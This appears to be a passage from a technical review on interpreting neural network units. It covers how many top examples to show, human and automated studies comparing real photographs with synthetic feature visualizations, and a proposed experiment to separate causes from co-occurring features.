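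Two rules can select examples of the same thing even when their lists overlap little. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a channel in an early layer may respond to something as common as red stripes, which appear in almost every photograph, so two lists can both show red stripes without sharing a photograph. A channel in a later layer may respond to trumpets, which are rare, so two lists of trumpets will probably share some photographs.

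If two rules agree on which M photographs show the pattern, but each picks k of them at random, the two rules will share, on average, a fraction k/M of their picks.

| Pattern | Photographs that show it (M) | Overlap, k = 8 | Overlap, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stripes | 20,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| Trumpets | 50 | 16% | 64% |

Two rules can therefore agree about the concept even when their lists overlap by less than 0.3, especially if the lists are short and the pattern is common. The comparison between sums and highest values is better evidence, because it uses the same layers and the same k for activation and relevance. It supports the claim that relevance lists depend less on how one combines the positions, but it doesn't show that they are easier to interpret or closer to what the unit encodes.

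### Choosing how many examples to show

A short list may miss some of what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers commonly look at the top nine images, which may all show only one of several things the unit responds to. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) searched GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for features whose top examples mostly share one word. The count fell from 219 with five examples per feature to 171 with seven and 164 with ten, because the longer lists included enough other words to disqualify some features.

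The small drop between seven and ten suggests that adding more top examples soon stops helping much. *Circuit Insights* reports that earlier work on automatic labels also found little improvement beyond five to ten top examples. But the list may still be incomplete at that point, since the eleventh-strongest item often shows the same thing as the first ten. In the mixture with a million items, a researcher could double the list from nine to eighteen and still see almost only the minority.

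Listing examples separately for each class can reveal more than a single long list does. When Achtibat and colleagues ranked photographs by one channel's relevance to different classes, they got strawberries, ambulances and hens, which have little in common except the red of the berries, the ambulances' stripes, and the hens' combs and wattles. The mixed list had already suggested red, but the separate lists showed how the network used it for each class.

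Near-duplicates can make a list of ten examples much less informative than ten distinct ones. If a standard legal notice makes up one sentence in 100,000, a corpus of a million sentences contains about ten copies, and they can fill the whole top ten. A corpus of 100,000 would contain about one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system that writes labels for sparse autoencoder features, removes repeated snippets, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, then keeps up to twelve. This doesn't remove copies of a notice that differ only in their dates. Selecting the top example from each block limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because ten copies can be the top examples in at most ten of a thousand blocks.

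A longer list may also make the common property harder to see, because the examples become more varied. It takes longer to inspect too, which matters to someone with thousands of units to name. It is sensible to remove duplicates first, then decide how far down the ranking the name should apply, and then draw as many examples from that range as a person can comfortably compare. For instance, if the name should cover the top 1% of a million photographs, twenty random photographs from those 10,000 are better evidence than the twenty highest.

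## How well real and synthetic examples help people predict a network's responses

A unit's examples should help people predict how it responds to new pictures. Researchers can test this by showing people the examples, then asking which of two new pictures activates the unit more. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. This test is stricter than asking whether the examples look coherent, because people can see a pattern in ten unrelated sentences that doesn't help them predict anything.

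### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of how well real and synthetic examples help people predict the responses of units inside a network. In earlier experiments, people predicted only a network's final decisions. Borowski and colleagues used Inception V1 and averaged each feature map over the whole image to get one score.

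A participant saw nine images that activated the unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new real photographs appeared in the middle, one with very high activation and one with very low activation, and the participant picked the one that belonged with the strongly activating images. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. A third condition had no reference images. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

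Ten people who knew this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many reference images people saw. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine highest and nine lowest | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
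| Second | Nine highest and nine lowest | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second | One highest | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |

Without reference images, people did little better than chance, so both kinds of image clearly helped. Assuming that participants either know the answer or guess, 92% correct means knowing it 84% of the time, and 82% means knowing it 64% of the time. People were also more confident with real images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

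This result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The direction of the difference is well supported, since it appeared in both experiments and in most layers, but its size is less certain. Accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment, which tested different units and mostly different kinds of participants, while accuracy with real images hardly changed.

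Participants predicted better with nine reference images than with one, and better when they saw the lowest-scoring images as well as the highest-scoring ones. Both changes helped more when the images were real. Several participants said they chose by elimination, rejecting a query that obviously resembled the low-scoring images even when they couldn't tell what the high-scoring images had in common. Part of the 92% therefore reflects knowledge of what the unit doesn't respond to, which top examples alone would not provide.

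In the second experiment, the thirteen lay participants did about as well as the ten experts. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the task evidently doesn't require training. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with nine that they or Olah and colleagues had picked because their synthetic images were easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was significant only when results for real and synthetic images were pooled. Published galleries may therefore be more representative than critics had feared, at least on this measure.

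The advantage of real images did not hold for every unit. For one unit, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with real images and only four did with synthetic ones. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to conclude much about either unit, but these results are a reason to look at both kinds of image when one kind makes no sense. Borowski and colleagues add that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not tell how.

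### Covering part of a photograph

Advocates of synthetic images could reply that this test misses the images' main advantage, which is isolating the cause of a response, because participants only had to recognise what usually goes with a high score. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a test in which knowing the cause should matter.

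The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of the same network and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should pick the copy that shows the eyes.

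Fifty people recruited online worked under each of five conditions:

- no reference images
- nine synthetic images
- nine top photographs
- five top photographs and four synthetic images
- nine top photographs, blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most

People were right 60 ± 3% of the time without any reference images and 67 ± 4% with synthetic ones (68% in the paper's abstract). The other three kinds of reference image gave 66% to 67%. All four kinds were significantly better than none, but synthetic images had no detectable advantage over photographs, and combining the two didn't help further.

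Simple rules came close to these figures. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is right about 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the picture. The two first authors, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of image are equally informative, because the margins allow a difference of about 5 points either way, and the benefit of seeing any reference images was only 7 points. The blurred photographs raise another doubt, because people did no better with them than with ordinary photographs, even though the blurred ones pointed directly to the important patch. Either people don't need that help, or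 the task is too coarse for it to improve their accuracy. The square was 90 pixels wide and would cover about a sixth of a picture 224 pixels wide, so it could easily hide the whole face, not just the eyes. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more, which also suggests that many pairs were hard to tell apart.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

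Both experiments used one network from 2014, for which Olah and colleagues had tuned their method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). These networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on about 400 million images instead of one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

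People shown real images predicted units' responses with about 80% accuracy in all nine networks. Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in those trained on more data, and they were slightly harder to predict in the newest networks than in Inception V1. People predicted more accurately with real images than with synthetic ones in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they found no method they could justify for making synthetic images for those networks.

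The researchers also addressed the objection that poor settings had put synthetic images at a disadvantage. For each unit, they searched for the strongest diversity term that still produced images at least as activating as the best photograph. They also tested a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its synthetic images cleaner. With synthetic images, people predicted the responses of this network's units significantly better than those of the ordinary version's units, but photographs still helped far more.

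For anyone who names units from top examples, the most important result from Zimmermann and colleagues is that accuracy fell when the queries were less extreme. In the standard test, the high-scoring query ranked just below the reference photographs, at about 190th in a dataset of roughly a million. For two networks, the researchers replaced it with a photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, made a matching change at the low end, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy with real images fell sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower two. With synthetic images, it was close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test synthetic images at lower percentiles because accuracy with them was already fairly low in the standard test.

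A photograph at the 99th percentile is still a strong example by most standards. If scores follow a bell curve, the two queries are about 7.1 standard deviations apart in the standard test and about 4.7 apart in the 99th-percentile version. So in the 99th-percentile version, people had trouble telling apart two photographs to which the unit responded very differently.

One possible explanation is that a unit has a separate group of extreme photographs with their own theme, so that the references came from one group and the new queries from another. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distributions of activation had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which makes a separate group less likely. This doesn't rule out a gradual change of theme, such as the one Oikarinen and Weng found in a unit that responds to skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Units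 that people predicted well at the extremes were also not reliably the ones they predicted well at less extreme activations, so a clear set of top examples doesn't guarantee that the name fits the rest of the range.

The result supports quantile sampling only indirectly. All the reference images came from the extremes, so nobody knows whether references from the 99th percentile would have restored the accuracy or whether moderately activating photographs are hard to predict from any examples.

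### Letting a computer take the test

Testing every unit of Inception V1 with people would cost about $25,000, by the estimate of Zimmermann and colleagues. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ be the query with the high score, q⁻ the one with the low score, and E⁺ and E⁻ the high-scoring and low-scoring reference images. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of a query to a set of references, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

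p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α sets how confident the judge is. Suppose that q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high-scoring references and 0.3 to the low-scoring ones, while q⁻ has 0.4 and 0.5. The bracket is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, which is positive, so the judge favours the correct answer. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

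These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because the human scores rest on about 30 answers per unit. The researchers then used the program to pick 84 untested units, half that it scored as easiest and half as hardest. New participants did much better on the easy units than on the hard ones. The automated test is therefore a good substitute for the human one, and the researchers used it to compare 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Inception V1 scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

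The program only compares pictures and has no information about what a unit responds to, yet the same units are easy or hard for it as for people. People may therefore also solve much of the task by judging overall resemblance. If so, real references have a built-in advantage, because a photograph resembles another photograph more than it resembles a synthetic image. Results from an untrained network also suggest this. Its units scored above chance, apparently because they depended heavily on colour, so a person can predict a unit quite well even if the network has learned nothing.

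For language models, automated tests usually use a written label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces them to simulation, a 2023 method from OpenAI in which a judge predicts the activation on each token. In detection, a later method that costs about 150 times less, the judge decides only whether the label fits a passage. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a version of simulation in which the judge rates every token from 0 ("nothing to do with the description") to 9 ("the strongest possible instance of the description"). The score is the correlation between these ratings and the real activations.

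Simulation covers more of a feature's range than a choice between two extremes, although a few very large activations can dominate a correlation. A low score may mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or that the label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* raises this objection and adapts the tests so that they need no label. Because text is awkward to optimise, tests of this type have mostly compared labels with each other and provide little evidence about whether real or synthetic examples help people more.

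### Amplifying and suppressing a feature

A benchmark from November 2026 tests a kind of image that lies between a photograph and a synthetic image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from a real photograph, change one sparse autoencoder feature in the network's representation of it, and turn the result back into a picture. For a patch with representation h, in which the feature has activation z and direction w, the edited representation is

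h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

The researchers scale the feature by a factor γ, where 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. They edit only the patches where the feature is most active. They then visualize the change with a separate decoder trained to reconstruct pictures from representations.

The highest-scoring photographs for one feature showed birds with pale tails. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or the bird being in flight. Amplifying the feature made the tail whiter, so a viewer could rule out the other three explanations without searching for photographs that distinguish between them.

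To test whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs each, for every combination of four datasets and two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (the latter trained on images and text). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two networks. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

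| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label based on top examples | 61.3 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 72.6 | 63.6 |
| Top examples | 63.7 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| Top examples and edited images | 66.0 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 67.5 |
| Top and bottom examples | 70.5 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Top and bottom examples and edited images | 72.0 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 75.1 | 72.7 |

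Adding bottom examples to the top ones raised accuracy by 5 points on average, while adding edited images raised it by less than 1. When the judge already had both top and bottom examples, edited images added another point. They helped in seven of the eight settings and slightly hurt in the eighth. If they had no effect, they would appear to help in at least seven of eight settings about 3.5% of the time, so the benefit is probably real but small. A researcher with limited time would gain more from adding bottom examples, which sorting the dataset already provides. This fits what Borowski and colleagues found with people.

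The photographs at the bottom of a sparse feature's axis share no theme, but they still help the judge see what distinguishes the top ones because they lack the feature.

Edited images may have helped so little because the edits often fail. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited images back into the network, the activation of a patch feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. A better decoder could make the method more useful. The edited images did worst with DINOv3 on ImageNet, where adding them to the top examples lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

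The written labels did worse than the pictures from which the same model had written them. In a smaller test on 200 features, the gap grew from 0.5 points with top examples alone to 5.8 points with all three kinds of evidence. A one-sentence label evidently leaves out some of what the pictures show. But the judge may also have used details of the pictures unrelated to the feature, so a higher score with pictures doesn't prove that it identified the feature more accurately.

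Gu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing pairs of photographs whose overall representations were more alike than those of 99% of random pairs, but which activated the feature very differently. The judge therefore gets less help from general resemblance to the top examples. This may be one reason why accuracy with top and bottom examples was about 72% here, compared with 92% in the first human experiment, though the networks, features and judges also differed. The benchmark did not include images optimised from noise, so it doesn't show whether those would do better or worse than photographs under these fairer conditions.

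### Whether the comparison is fair to synthetic images

In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, the real reference images and the high-scoring query came from neighbouring ranks of the same dataset, so they are likely to share other features common at those ranks, including some that don't affect the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to branches, and its top photographs all show birds on branches. A participant who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to birds will still choose a bird on a branch over a car, and will score as well as someone who understands the unit. Participants who see synthetic images of only the branch can't score any higher on such a pair.

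Borowski and colleagues defend using natural queries on the grounds that people want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that advocates of synthetic images had presented freedom from natural images as a strength. This is fair. Examples that include what usually appears alongside the cause of a response may even work best for predicting responses to ordinary inputs. But the defence doesn't extend to choosing queries from the extremes, where the cause and its usual accompaniments probably appear together most reliably. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network will respond to a bird without a branch, or a branch without a bird, which may become relevant when the inputs change.

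The difference in activation strength is harder to remove. Synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable. Viewers of synthetic images therefore have to extrapolate from activations that no photograph reaches.

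All three human studies used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, so their results may not hold for later methods. The diffusion-based images of Zhou and colleagues look much more like photographs and produce activations closer to those of real top examples, which should remove some of synthetic images' disadvantage. Raters found these images clearer than older synthetic ones, but that doesn't show that the images help people predict a network's responses. If newer images do well because they resemble photographs, that would support realism more than optimisation.

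### A decisive comparison

A better experiment would vary the reference images and the queries independently. The references could be the highest-scoring photographs, photographs from the whole range of scores, older synthetic images, newer synthetic images, or no images at all. Every set that contains images would have the same number of them. The high-scoring queries could come from the top, the 99th percentile, the 85th percentile and the middle of the range. The two photographs in a pair should look alike overall, as in the benchmark of Gu and colleagues.

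Half of the pairs should separate the likely cause from its usual companion, for example by pairing a photograph of a bare branch with one of a bird in the sky. Researchers can find such pairs in a large dataset or make them by erasing part of a photograph, then measure the unit's response to each image to establish the right answer. If synthetic images isolate causes, people who see them should do better on the separated pairs than people who see top photographs, even if they do worse on ordinary pairs. If top photographs still lead to better predictions on the separated pairs, the main argument for optimisation fails in practice. Photographs from the whole range should help more than top examples on queries from the middle, and if they don't, there is little reason to prefer them for this purpose.

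As a control, the same people should also answer some questions about random directions.

The study would need about 1,250 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, and more if answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to agree. The occlusion experiment had 900 per condition. Five kinds of reference, four ranges of query and two kinds of pair make 40 conditions, so the study would need at least 50,000 answers in total, which is fewer than the 76,000 valid ones from the nine-network study.
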